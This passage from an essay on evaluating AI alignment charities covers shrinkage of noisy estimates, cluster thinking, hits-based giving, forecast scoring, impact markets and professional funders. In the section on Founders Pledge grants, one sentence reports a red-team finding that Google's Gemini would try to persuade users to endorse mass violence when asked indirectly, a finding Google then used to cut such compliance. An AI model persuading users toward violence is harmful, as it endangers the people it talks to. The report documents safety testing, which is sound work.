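The order of the options can change when some estimates are rougher than others. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post described ten boxes of gold coins, each with a label estimating the number inside. One box held 50 coins and was labelled correctly. The other nine each held 45, but their labels were each off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest was 60. A person who trusted the labels would choose the box labelled 60 and get 45 coins instead of 50.

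The blogger titotal simulated the same mistake for charities in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026). Thirty programmes had true effects drawn from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per $1 million. The estimates had a typical error of 50 lives for half the programmes and 200 for the other half. The programme with the highest estimate came from the more uncertain half 93 per cent of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. A donor who ignored the uncertain half would have saved nearly twice as many lives. Shrinkage, which gave the estimates a weight of 0.8 in the more certain half and 0.2 in the other, did slightly better still and picked the right half about 75 per cent of the time.

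The simulation worked well because titotal knew the true spread of the effects and the errors, which real donors don't. The estimates also share some errors, which cancel when organisations are compared, so a correction that treats all the errors as independent will be too strong. It will also be too strong if the analyst has already rechecked the top estimates and removed some of the errors that had inflated them. GiveWell relies mainly on such checks. It also multiplies the estimated effect of deworming programmes by 0.13, because most of the evidence that they raise incomes comes from follow-ups to a single experiment. But titotal is not convinced that this is enough, since GiveWell still seems to treat each programme in isolation.

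*Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, reports that scrutiny revealed major problems in one of the most prominent sources of cost-effectiveness estimates for aid. Estimates for alignment have had far fewer readers to catch their errors. A donor with limited time should therefore shrink the estimates first, then check the two or three that remain at the top, looking especially for reasons they might be too high.

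The optimiser's curse also affects judgements made without numbers. Someone who hears 30 pitches and supports the most exciting one has still picked the top of a noisy list. Coverage Critic (2019) makes this point about informal comparisons between groups, which also combine uncertainty, possible bias and a search for the best. In titotal's view, gut feelings are likely to make the problem worse.

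### One model or several perspectives

Karnofsky later proposed a different way to limit the damage from one bad number. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) describes two ways to reach a decision. In sequence thinking, a donor divides the decision into questions, makes a best guess at each answer and accepts whatever conclusion follows. In cluster thinking, the donor looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as a cost-effectiveness model, expert opinion and the record of similar projects. They see which option each perspective favours and give the most weight to the perspectives least likely to change with more information.

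Karnofsky illustrates the difference with a charity that vaccinates children and another that does research to help people colonise space. The sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar, then reduces the estimates to allow for uncertainty. In his example, the vaccination estimate is divided by 4 and the space estimate by 8,000. The sequence thinker still prefers space research if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high, which can easily happen when the estimate depends on a guess about how many people might live in space. The cluster thinker treats the whole calculation as one uncertain point in favour of space research. They choose the vaccination charity because it also has a good estimate, seems better run, has more expert support and belongs to a group of charities with a better record.

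Karnofsky calls this "sandboxing" an uncertain perspective. A shaky argument that one option is 100,000 times as good as another has no more influence on the decision than a shaky argument that it is ten times as good. This protects donors against forgotten steps in an argument. He cites a case for paying to have one's body frozen after death that depends on ten propositions, each given a probability of 50 to 80 per cent. The overall chance is then between 0.1 and 11 per cent. If just one of the ten actually has a chance of one in 100,000, the overall chance is at least 50,000 times lower.

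Karnofsky says cluster thinking is also closer to how successful forecasters work. They combine several models and worry when one differs wildly from the rest. If one of many components gives a result 10 billion times as large as the others, it is more likely to have a programming error than to have found something real.

Cluster thinking is hard to check because nobody else can see how much weight a donor gives each perspective. If a donor says the overall picture favours an organisation, a critic has no input to dispute, and the donor can give more weight to whichever perspective supports the group they already liked. Cluster thinking can also hide large differences in effectiveness. A commenter on Karnofsky's 2011 essay argued that charities plausibly differ by many orders of magnitude, and that people's intuitions often miss this.

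Karnofsky admits that he at first resisted several ideas he later considered extremely important, including other people's views about the most worrying global catastrophic risks. They had seemed like naive chains of logic to him, but he later concluded that people had researched them more thoroughly than he realised. A donor who had relied on conventional opinion would probably have rejected alignment as a cause for the same reason.

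This objection is weaker once the donor has decided to give to alignment. The organisations left to choose between all depend on the same unusual argument, and ordinary signs such as competence and a good record can help separate them. Karnofsky recommends using sequence thinking to generate and discuss ideas and cluster thinking to make the final choice. He thought that GiveWell's calculations had probably done more good by making the staff clarify and debate their views than by marking some charities as more cost-effective than others. An alignment donor following this advice would build the model, find out which input matters most, and then treat the result as one perspective among several.

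### The case for funding likely failures

In 2016, Karnofsky defended a much bolder approach, which he called hits-based giving. Open Philanthropy was willing to support work with a more than 90 per cent chance of failing. He considered a $1 million grant with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths as promising as one of the same size that would certainly prevent 500. He suspected that much of the best philanthropy consisted of a few enormous successes and many failures.

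Karnofsky's examples include the Rockefeller Foundation, whose agricultural research helped to start the Green Revolution, a huge increase in harvests in poor countries. Another is Katharine McCormick, who paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Neither had strong evidence in advance that the work would succeed. Karnofsky argues that good evidence usually takes a lot of money to produce, so a funder who insists on it will mostly find ideas that others have already supported. Philanthropists are also freer than companies or governments to fund unproven ideas, because they don't have to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide public.

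Hits-based giving is consistent with shrinkage because it assumes that projects differ enormously. That assumption corresponds to the widest prior in the table, where the bold guess wins easily. Open Philanthropy later listed the approach among Karnofsky's ideas that remained central to its grantmaking.

But a funder who expects nine grants out of ten to fail can explain away almost any run of failures. The historical examples are successes that people remember, and Karnofsky acknowledges that they may be misleading. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study to count Open Philanthropy's successes and offered $1,500 to anyone who would do it.

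Such a count could be quite informative. If the chance of success in the earlier example is 2 per cent rather than 10, the risky grant will prevent 100 deaths on average instead of 500. A funder who makes 20 such grants has a 67 per cent chance of seeing no successes if the true rate is 2 per cent, but a 12 per cent chance if it is 10 per cent. Seeing no successes would therefore be good evidence of the lower rate. In alignment, however, funders may be unable to tell a success from a failure even years later, so they can go on believing in the higher rate.

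Karnofsky expects a hits-based funder to understand a field deeply, or to have a close and trusting relationship with someone who does, and to look for the best arguments against each grant. This standard is a further problem for small donors. A donor without that knowledge has at best the same low chance of success as others who bet on unproven ideas, and no particular reason to expect the successes to be large enough to make up for the failures.

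### Turning evidence without numbers into odds

Suppose a donor has no cost-effectiveness estimate for a group that tests AI models. For simplicity, they assume the group is either ordinary (1×) or very good (10×). Under the narrow prior, a very good group is about a seventh as likely as an ordinary one. This gives the group about a 12.5 per cent chance of being very good and an expected value of about 2.1×.

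The donor then speaks to an engineer at an AI company who has no connection to the group. The engineer says the company delayed a release because the group's test revealed a problem that the company's own staff had missed. To use this evidence, the donor needs a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the group is very good divided by the probability if it is ordinary. They guess that 30 per cent of very good groups could point to such a case, compared with 5 per cent of ordinary ones. The ratio is 6, so the odds that the group is very good rise from 1:7 to 6:7, or about 46 per cent, and the expected value rises to about 5.2×.

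One conversation has therefore changed the expected value about as much as many numerical estimates would. The two percentages are guesses, but the result is not very sensitive to their ratio. A ratio of 3 would give 3.7× and a ratio of 12 would give 6.7×. If the donor had looked for such a case and found none, the expected value would have fallen only slightly, to 1.9×, because most very good groups can't point to one either.

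The engineer's account is valuable because ordinary groups seldom have anything like it. Other kinds of evidence can also be judged by how rarely ordinary groups have them. For instance, an organisation may explain who will use its research, which decision it should affect and roughly when. An organisation with no real plan will find it hard to give an explanation that holds up when a donor calls the people it names. If nobody checks, the details add little, since anyone can invent them.

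When people give up time or money to use a result, their use of it is good evidence that the result is valuable. A research team that spends three months building on a method must expect to gain from it. If the method's inventors paid the team to try it, those three months are much weaker evidence of the method's value.

Donors can also learn from knowledgeable people who change their minds, particularly if they had publicly taken the opposite view. When a critic of an organisation reads its new results and becomes a supporter, that is stronger evidence than praise from a long-standing supporter, who would probably have praised the results anyway. The donor should ask what changed the critic's mind, because a change prompted by a new experiment counts for more than one prompted by a new job at the organisation.

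An organisation's other claims are more believable when it admits its failures. Suppose one group reports success for 90 per cent of the projects that worked and 80 per cent of those that did not. Its reports of success have a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so donors learn almost nothing from them. If a second group reports success for 90 per cent of the projects that worked but only 20 per cent of those that did not, the ratio is 4.5. In a 2014 essay, GiveWell described its early figures for the cost of saving a life as over-optimistic. That admission is a reason to take its later figures more seriously, provided GiveWell also changed its methods.

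Several pieces of evidence can be much stronger together. If two independent items have ratios of 6 and 2, their combined ratio is 12. Karnofsky gives the most weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. The shrinkage formula shows why. If four analysts independently make the bold guess and their average is 100×, the error falls from 1.0 for a single guess to 0.5 for the average, and the shrunken median rises from 2.5× to 10×. But if they share 80 per cent of the variance in their errors, perhaps because they all relied on the same blog post, the median rises only to about 2.8×.

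### Convincing signs that carry little information

Some signs impress donors but are almost as common among ordinary organisations as among very good ones. A polished proposal shows that someone at the organisation writes well or has access to a language model. If 80 per cent of very good organisations and 70 per cent of ordinary ones have a polished proposal, seeing one raises the expected value in the example only from 2.1× to 2.3×. A confusing proposal is slightly more informative, although it may just mean that the researchers dislike fundraising.

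Prestige usually reflects something an organisation or its staff did in the past, so a donor who already knows about that work learns little from the prestige. A famous university on a founder's CV is evidence of general ability, which many founders of ineffective organisations also have. Prestige is most useful when the donor knows nothing else, and should count for less as they learn more about the work itself.

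Shared social circles are more misleading because they can make one opinion look like many. In his case for hits-based giving, Karnofsky disclosed that he had become friends with people who shared his interest in effective altruism, and that he lived with some of them. He argued that refusing their advice would exclude some of the people whose judgement he valued most, but acknowledged the risk of an "echo chamber". A donor who hears several people from the same circle recommend an organisation should ask each of them where they first heard about it and what they have seen for themselves.

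A donor's own enthusiasm is also poor evidence that an organisation is effective. People tend to feel convinced when they like the founders, share their worldview or have already spent a weekend reading about their work, but none of these is more likely if the organisation is effective. Donors can partly guard against this by writing down in advance what evidence would change their minds, which makes it harder to adjust the standard later.

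### Is convincing impact "cost-effective enough"?

The reply to hollowing on LessWrong was right that a donor can act without a numerical estimate. The engineer's story raised the expected value of the imaginary testing group from 2.1× to 5.2×, which is more than the 4.3× left after shrinking the bold guess. An organisation with strong evidence of this kind will often be a better choice than one with only a spectacular estimate.

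The reply is wrong because evidence that an organisation has an impact need not be evidence that the impact is large. A donor might know for certain that one group is worth 1×, while the testing group is worth 5.2× on average but is still slightly more likely than not to be ordinary. A donor who waits to be convinced will choose the certain group and do about a fifth as much good on average. To indicate a large impact, evidence must be more likely for a very good organisation than for an ordinary one. Much of the evidence that convinces donors, such as a published paper or a grateful graduate, only distinguishes an ordinary organisation from a useless one.

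The reply also leaves out cost. Two organisations might each persuade an AI company to adopt a safety test, one with a budget of $300,000 and the other with $6 million. A donor could find both impacts convincing, but if the tests are equally useful, the first organisation achieved as much with a twentieth of the money. A convincing past success also doesn't show what the next donation would add, since the organisation may already have all the money it can use well.

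For a donor who has decided to give to alignment, convincing evidence is enough when it makes an organisation look like a better use of the money than the best alternative they know of, and when further investigation is unlikely to be worth the effort. A donor with $500 to give may reach that point after one good conversation, but someone giving away most of a large inheritance, as hollowing planned to, should keep looking for much longer.

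## Can expert judgement and forecasts stand in for measurement?

Donors who can't measure an organisation's impact can ask knowledgeable people to put numbers on their judgements. These numbers are easy to mistake for measurements. How far a donor should trust them depends on whether each judge is consistent, whether the judges agree with one another, and whether anyone can check the answers later.

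### The price of an extra researcher

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked readers with experience in AI alignment, especially in grantmaking, how they valued different goods. In *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, he reports 61 responses, of which he discarded 11, mostly because people had failed a question that checked whether they understood the task. People who manage different sums value a dollar differently, so he asked them to compare everything with one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a programme like MATS, meaning a typical graduate rather than the last one admitted. The median answer was that giving $1 million to a smart grantmaker who shares the respondent's values was worth eight such researchers, or $125,000 per researcher.

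Readers quoted other medians in the comments. Together they imply these exchange rates:

| Good | Value in researchers | Value at $125,000 per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Typical AI policy specialist | 0.7 | $88,000 |
| Typical AI journalist | 1.2 | $150,000 |
| Good video explainer | 2 | $250,000 |
| Technical AI academic | 5 | $625,000 |
| Extraordinary AI policy specialist | 15 | $1.9 million |
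| Improving a big AI company's approach to safety by 5 percentage points | 20 | $2.5 million |
| Improving US AI policy by 5 percentage points | 65 | $8.1 million |

One reader drew out some odd implications. Matching the improvement in US policy would take 93 typical policy specialists, or just over four extraordinary ones. An extraordinary technical researcher was worth one and two-thirds times as much as a new organisation. The reader thought a couple of the implications sounded very wrong, but would not say which.

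Some of the oddness may come from comparing medians. Suppose three respondents value a journalist at 1, 2 and 10 researchers, and a policy specialist at 4, 1 and 2. Both medians are 2, so the journalist and the specialist look equally valuable, yet two of the three respondents think the journalist is worth at least twice as much. Comparing medians can therefore produce an exchange rate that few respondents would accept.

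Readers disagreed most sharply about policy. One found it extremely implausible that a 5 per cent improvement in US policy was worth only as much as 13 academics or $8.1 million given to a good grantmaker. The US government can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies, and this reader thought respondents greatly overrated the alignment community by comparison. A second reader mostly agreed but argued that the best AI think tanks ask for $2 million to $5 million and seem fairly influential, so a grantmaker with $8 million might be able to improve policy that much. A third asked how these think tanks were influential.

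A fourth reader thought people were arguing about a definition, because improving the government's competence on AI risk by 5 per cent is easy if that competence is close to zero. But Alexander had defined the improvement as moving the middle of the range of possible policies from the 50th to the 55th percentile, judged by each respondent's own idea of a good outcome. After being told this, the reader still leaned towards the 32.5 video explainers that the survey treated as equal in value to the improvement. The survey's categories of people were just as loosely defined. One commenter thought that, among researchers who might be called exceptional, the best could have at least 10,000 times the impact of the worst.

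A donor can still use the survey's $125,000 to set a threshold. At that price, an extra MATS place at $40,800 is worth funding if it raises the fellow's chance of becoming a safety researcher by at least 33 percentage points. Since 80 per cent of alumni work on AI safety, the place meets that threshold if no more than 47 per cent of fellows would have entered the field anyway. The donor can't get the actual percentage from the survey. The calculation assumes that the extra fellow is as good as a typical one, which readers of the survey disputed.

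Alexander warns that the median comes from a wide range of answers and recommends the results only as a very rough starting point. If the answers typically differed from the median by a factor of ten, chance alone could make the median of 50 answers too high or too low by a factor of about two. A larger survey would reduce that error, but it would not correct mistakes that most respondents share, and respondents who all read the same blog may share some. Separating policy people from technical people, or giving more weight to the most experienced, hardly changed the results.

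Another reader found that support for policy work, outreach and technical research each formed a cluster in the answers. This suggests that respondents had real views and weren't typing random numbers, although those views could be wrong. The survey is therefore decent evidence of what people in the field consider a reasonable price. A donor could use it to question a programme that costs $1 million per additional researcher, but not to choose between a journalist at 1.2 and a researcher at 1.

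### Comparing two things at a time

*Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* points out that asking how much better one thing is than another is more concrete than asking what a thing is worth. Nuño Sempere built an app based on this idea. A judge compares two items at a time and estimates how many times as valuable the first is as the second, and the app uses the answers to rank all the items.

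In Sempere's *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, six researchers each spent an hour or two comparing the value of 15 documents, which ranged from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Sempere gave one document a value of 1 and worked out the others by multiplying along chains of comparisons. In his illustration, three chains give the same document values of 60, 20 and 25, and he takes their geometric mean, about 31.

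Different chains of comparisons often gave different values for the same ratio. Misha Yagudin's answers made document M twice as valuable as L, L 100 times as valuable as K, and K twice as valuable as J, which implies that M was worth 400 times as much as J, but when he compared M and J directly, he answered 33. Gavin Leech took particular care to be consistent and mostly was, but even in his answers one ratio was 10 by one chain and 50,000 by another.

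The method of reconciling such answers also affects the result. The geometric mean of 400 and 33 is about 115. A commenter suggested instead placing all the documents on a logarithmic scale to minimise the squared errors across every comparison. For Yagudin's four answers, this would make M about 62 times as valuable as J. The result is closer to 33 because 33 is a single guess, while 400 is the product of three guesses, each with its own error.

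The judges ranked the documents in fairly similar orders but disagreed widely about the sizes of the gaps. Fin Moorhouse's values covered 5.1 orders of magnitude, so he rated his top document about 130,000 times as valuable as his bottom one. Leech's covered 12.6, a factor of about 4 trillion. One commenter defended a gap of 11 orders of magnitude between the book *Superintelligence* and a short wiki entry, arguing that the entry had 100,000 times fewer readers, concerned an issue 1,000 times less important and contained 1,000 times fewer new points. Another pointed to an essay arguing that charities within one field probably differ by less than a factor of about five. A donor's view of how large such differences can be affects how far to shrink a bold estimate.

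Sempere then studied a problem closer to a donor's. For *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), he asked six people whose judgement he trusted to value nine grants, four years after Open Philanthropy had made them. Most used both the app and a tree in which they compared each grant with a reference grant, and the reference grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work. They gave ranges that they were 90 per cent sure contained the true value.

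Five people estimated the value of the same nine grants with both methods, and in 19 of the 45 cases a person's two ranges for a grant did not overlap. This happened for six of the nine grants with one person and for only one grant with another. A judge who gives a range of 10 to 100 with one method and 500 to 1,000 with the other was far too confident in at least one of them.

About a month later, most of the judges discussed the grants for an hour and then revised their estimates. They now mostly agreed, though some ranges were so wide that agreement was easy. For one grant, the final ranges included 0.1 to 1,000 and −16 to 54, the second of which allows for the grant having done harm. The judges may have converged because they learned facts from one another or because of social pressure. Sempere considers convergence a weak sign of accuracy and suggests having a separate group value the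 same grants independently.

Many of the judges attributed most of the value to a single grant. One attributed 71 per cent of it to research on the global politics of AI at Oxford, home of the group that became GovAI, and thought several other grants were close to worthless. If they are right, a donor who could identify the best one or two organisations would do much better than one who divided the money equally. But the judges had four years of results to look back on, which a donor choosing today does not have.

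The exercise took between 2.6 and 4.9 hours per grant. For important decisions, Sempere recommends building an explicit model instead, and he sketched one for GovAI. He assumed a 12 per cent chance of human-level AI before 2030, a 30 per cent chance that it would then be built in Britain, a 90 per cent chance that DeepMind would build it, and a 5-percentage-point increase in the chance of a good outcome thanks to GovAI. Multiplying these gives a fall in risk of about 16 basis points. Sempere reported 8.1, apparently because he also multiplied by the 50 per cent chance of a good outcome without GovAI. When he replaced the single numbers with ranges, he reported 52 basis points, but his ranges give about 5. He published every step, so readers can catch such mistakes.

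In *How do we know that "good research" is good?* (2024), Ruby distinguishes research that people know is good because it works from research that other good researchers consider good. Ruby thinks work on aligning superintelligent AI can only be judged the second way, since nobody can yet see whether it works. If the researchers who judge one another's work share a mistake, their ratings will agree and all be wrong, and better methods of combining opinions won't fix this.

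### Forecasts attached to grants

An advantage of forecasts is that people can eventually check them. Open Philanthropy's staff began recording numerical predictions in early 2016, according to its page *Internal Forecasts*. Staff who recommend a grant can add predictions to the write-up, each with a probability and a date, and later mark them true or false. One prediction gave a 70 per cent chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries other than the UK by January 2018.

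The usual way to score such predictions is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not. Suppose a funder makes four predictions about an invented grant to a group that tests AI models:

| Prediction | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group releases its test by December | 80% | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
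| Two AI companies use the test within a year | 60% | No | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| The lead researcher leaves within a year | 30% | No | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| The funder wants to renew the grant | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |

The errors add up to 0.50, so the Brier score is 0.125. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always answered 50 per cent would score 0.25. Most of this funder's error comes from the prediction about AI companies, which is also the one closest to an effect on risk.

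Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed Open Philanthropy's prediction record across all its causes. By March 2022 its staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were due. Of those due, staff had marked 382 as true and 361 as false, could not assess 115, and had not yet scored the other 487.

The staff were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that events they considered 60 per cent likely happened about 60 per cent of the time. Events they gave a 10 per cent chance or less, and 6 per cent on average, happened 12 per cent of the time. Their calibration failed most clearly on the eight predictions they made with more than 90 per cent confidence. Only slightly more than half of these came true, so presumably five did. Eight is a tiny sample, but if each prediction really had a 95 per cent chance of coming true, three or more would fail less than 1 per cent of the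 time. Staff may have overstated their confidence because they wanted grants approved.

The overall Brier score was 0.217, only a little better than the 0.25 from always answering 50 per cent. The score breaks down as follows:

0.217 = 0.004 (miscalibration) − 0.037 (resolution) + 0.250 (uncertainty in the events themselves)

Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Someone would score 0.037 by sorting predictions into two equal groups, with 69 per cent coming true in one and 31 per cent in the other. Forecasts with this resolution are useful, but they do not come close to identifying which grants will reach their goals. The staff produced most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes, and Prieto was not sure that spending much longer on them would be worthwhile.

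Even this record may overstate the staff's accuracy. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and could choose easy questions or interpret an ambiguous result generously. The unscored predictions were often about grants that Open Philanthropy might renew, so they may differ from the scored ones in unknown ways. In a quarter of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, predictions scored no better than chance. GiveWell's review of its own grant forecasts was similarly incomplete, with results for 198 of the 660 forecasts it made between 2021 and 2023. GiveWell judged its score reasonable but thought its forecasting process needed a lot of work.

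About half of Open Philanthropy's predictions looked two years ahead or less. Longer forecasts were no less accurate, possibly because the staff avoided distant questions that seemed too hard. The effect of alignment work on the risk of catastrophe may take much longer to appear. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser found it difficult to learn much from past forecasts of ten years or more, because many were too vague to score and the facts needed to check others were hard to find.

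### Why accuracy on milestones is not accuracy on impact

A grant's expected value depends on the chance that it reaches its milestone and on how much good the milestone does. A forecaster's track record shows only how well they estimate the first. Suppose two funders agree that a group has an 80 per cent chance of getting AI companies to use its test, but one thinks this would do 10 units of good and the other thinks it would do 1. Assuming that failure would achieve nothing, they value the grant at 8 and 0.8 units. If a perfect forecaster told them the group was certain to succeed, their values would rise to 10 and 1, which still differ by a factor of ten.

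People who forecast well in the short term may also read too much into early results. David Rhys-Bernard collected 25,000 forecasts from 1,400 people about the effects of seven randomised experiments. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results* reports that expert forecasters did better than academics by some measures, but that forecasters strongly overestimated how closely short-term results were related to long-term ones. A donor who sees a training programme place most of its graduates would probably make the same mistake when judging the graduates' eventual effect on AI risk.

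Some of Open Philanthropy's predictions that seem closer to impact are predictions of someone's opinion, such as an 80 per cent chance that it would want to renew a grant, or a 75 per cent chance that a trusted expert would consider the work "very good" after two years. A staff member who knew the expert well could score well on the second kind for that reason alone.

Forecasts don't settle what would have happened without a grant either. A funder can ask how likely a law is to pass with the grant and without it, and subtract one from the other, but only one of the two forecasts can be scored, because the funder either makes the grant or doesn't. A forecaster who says 50 per cent with the grant and 10 per cent without it can be well calibrated across the grants that go ahead and still be wrong about the difference the money makes.

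A grant forecast is most useful for catching a bad theory of change early. If a group says its research matters because AI companies will adopt it, a donor can write down the chance that this happens within two years, and give less next time if it doesn't. A donor can also check whether a grantmaker's predictions come true before relying on the grantmaker's view of which groups are competent. Both uses make sense even if a good Brier score isn't evidence of good grants.

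### Paying for success afterwards

In retroactive funding, a funder promises to pay for good results once they are achieved, so it doesn't have to predict which projects will succeed. Since most projects need money before they have results, investors can pay the costs in return for impact certificates, which are shares in whatever the funder pays later. An investor who pays $10,000 for a project and expects it to have a 20 per cent chance of success needs to receive at least $50,000 if it succeeds to break even on average.

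Supporters hope that investors will find small projects that large funders have no time to review. For example, an investor might know that an unknown researcher is unusually good and profit from that knowledge. The funder then only has to examine the projects that seem to have worked.

Astral Codex Ten and the prediction-market company Manifold tested this in 2023 with projects related to forecasting. Investors put $33,220 into 18 projects, and five judges valued the results six months later. The judges' median valuations came to $21,125, but the funders raised their offers for two projects they particularly liked and paid $31,125 in total. Only three projects made a profit for their investors. The most profitable was a course on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland, whose investor put in $300 and received $7,500.

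The judges could easily see what had happened in that course, which drew 60 students when the teacher had expected about ten, but putting a value on it was much harder. Alexander, one of the judges, assumed that 5 per cent of the students over three years would become committed to the ideas and that half of those would have done so anyway. He then guessed what the remaining few might give or achieve, and arrived at about $100,000, or 13 times the judges' median. He suspected that such calculations overestimate people's commitment, but the judges might equally have undervalued teaching.

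The judges disagreed most about an attempt to build an impact market for investigative journalism in India. Marcus Abramovitch, who later worked on the study of AI safety YouTubers, recommended paying $50,000, while the median recommendation was $1,000. He thought the project would be worth either a lot or nothing. Because it wasn't finished, the judges had to predict its future, as ordinary grantmakers do. Astral Codex Ten offered to wait and pay up to $10,000 if the project succeeded.

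The trials closer to AI safety produced little. Manifund offered certificates for essays entered in Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, but had no official partnership with the organisers. Its site lists 12 projects for the contest, none of which won, according to Manifund.

A broader market followed in 2024 for projects that had applied for Astral Codex Ten grants without receiving one. Five funders agreed to consider paying for successes a year later. They included the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which combines the views of several recommenders. The funders would judge each success as if it were a new application that was certain to succeed. Investors provided about $50,000 for 12 projects, compared with $1.35 million in ordinary grants for 33 projects in the same round. According to Astral Codex Ten's announcement, Manifund would pay investors in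 dollars they could only give to charity, so they couldn't keep any profit.

In another 2024 trial, for projects that helped Manifold's community, the best results came from projects that had received no money from investors. Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked as well. It also found judging slow and not much fun, and fewer of Manifold's staff took part each month. After three rounds that year, it had not found a case in which certificates led to better funding decisions. In a later account, *What happened to impact markets?*, Manifund still considers impact markets the best known system for coordinating philanthropy on a large scale, but accepts that its plan to prove this with small tests "didn't pan out". Nobody signed up for a session that the author had proposed on the subject at a conference attended by several of the idea's best-known supporters.

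Small budgets and confusing rules explain part of this, and larger funders could fix both. But even a large market for alignment work would need a judge of impact. After a year, a judge can see whether a group released its test and whether companies used it, but not whether the test lowered the risk of catastrophe. Investors can only guess what the final judge will think, so if that judge counts citations, they will look for projects that produce citations.

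Certificates also fail to penalise harm. Imagine a project with an even chance of doing $100,000 of good or $200,000 of harm. On average it does $50,000 of harm, but its certificates pay either $100,000 or nothing, so investors should value them at $50,000. To discourage such projects, the funder has to refuse to pay for them even when they turn out well, which means judging how dangerous each project looked when it began.

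A commenter on *What happened to impact markets?* also objected that much of the work would have happened without the later payment, and that people have little incentive to start a project if they aren't confident that anyone will pay. A funder who wants to change what people do therefore has to announce a budget and clear criteria in advance. A donor who pays for past work without having announced these may still do good by giving a proven team more money, but should judge the gift by what the team will do next.

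### AI systems as evaluators

Judging is slow, so some people have turned to language models. Manifund plans to value impact by making and publishing many spreadsheets, some of them with Anthropic's model Claude. It may compare funds that give to AI safety before it compares individual charities. A tool called Squiggle AI writes estimates in Squiggle, a programming language for calculations with uncertain numbers. In the comments on *Introducing Squiggle AI*, one user reports using it for cost-benefit analyses and another for cost-effectiveness estimates in research on Islamic charitable giving. These comments show that people find the tool convenient, but not that its estimates are accurate.

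A donor can test an AI evaluator in much the same way as a human one. Sempere's consistency check takes only minutes with a model. The donor asks it how many times as valuable A is as B, B as C, and A as C, then checks whether the first two answers multiply to give the third. It's also worth repeating each question with the two organisations in the opposite order, and with a proposal rewritten in plainer language. If the ranking changes, the presentation is affecting the model's answers.

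To test a model's forecasts, the donor needs questions whose answers became known only after the model's training ended. Otherwise the answers may be in its training data, as Sempere's results could be for a model asked today about Open Philanthropy's 2018 grants. The donor should also compare the model's Brier score with the scores of people who answered the same questions, because 0.15 on easy questions can be less impressive than 0.22 on hard ones.

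Running a model 100 times is much less informative than asking 100 independent experts, because the runs are likely to share many errors. If the model learned about AI safety largely from the field's own forums, its agreement with human experts is weak evidence that either is right.

It is safer to have a model check someone else's calculation, because the donor can verify what it finds. For instance, a model given Sempere's estimate for GovAI could point out the mistake in the multiplication, and the donor could confirm it with a calculator. It would still take judgement to decide whether GovAI's work raises the chance of a good outcome by 5 points.

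## Should a donor follow the professional funders?

Donors who don't want to rely on an AI model's judgement, or on their own, can turn to professional grantmakers. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work for AI safety, and that together they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They see budgets, references and unpublished results that few small donors could get. A donor can give them money to distribute, or donate directly to the organisations they fund. Either option makes sense only if the grantmakers choose well and more money would still be useful.

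### How the main funders decide

Coefficient Giving has published what it looks for in an AI governance grant: a sound theory of change, a track record, strategic judgement, awareness of risks, a cost-effective budget and a grant size that suits the fund. Its staff weigh these without a fixed formula, then recommend which grants Good Ventures, long its main funder, or other donors should fund. Luke Muehlhauser, whose team handles AI governance and policy, writes in *lukeprog's quick takes* that the staff often disagree about which grants are good enough and have never decided by majority vote.

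Longview Philanthropy also advises donors on which grants to make. Its website lists questions it considers, and its recommendations include numerical predictions of the main outcomes. Donors see these predictions, but rejected applicants may not learn whether Longview made any about them.

At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5, and colleagues may add their own scores. The fund makes the grant if the average is above a threshold, which was historically 2.0 to 2.5 and later rose to 2.9. One manager guessed that they did an explicit calculation for 5 to 20 per cent of grants. Another preferred to compare each application with a grant that was barely worth making. If such a grant costs $20,000 and an applicant wants $60,000, the applicant's project has to promise more good than three such grants.

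That fund is now closing. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that few others made grants for AI safety when the fund began in 2017, but several funders now run large programmes. EA Funds is replacing it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team and aims to support projects early, decide fast and tolerate failure. The old fund's record may be a poor guide to the new one, since the team and the strategy have both changed.

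Founders Pledge chooses gaps it wants to fill and then explains its grants in public. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth about $1.16 million in total. The largest, $500,000, went to FAR.AI, which had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence if asked indirectly. FAR.AI told Google, which then built its own tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This is good evidence that FAR.AI's work changes what companies do. But Founders Pledge gives no scores and does not describe the applicants it turned down, so a donor can't see how close the choice was.

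Manifund gives individual experts, called regrantors, budgets to spend without anyone else's approval. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 of them have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million. Between April 2025 and June 2026 they made 146 grants, averaging about $14,000. They publish their reasons, though some are very short. Richard Ngo gave $100,000 to Apart Research, which helps newcomers do safety research, and explained the grant in one sentence. Neel Nanda asked Forethought to apply, gave it $200,000 and set out what he took its theory of change to be.

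### Dividing money by the value of the next dollar

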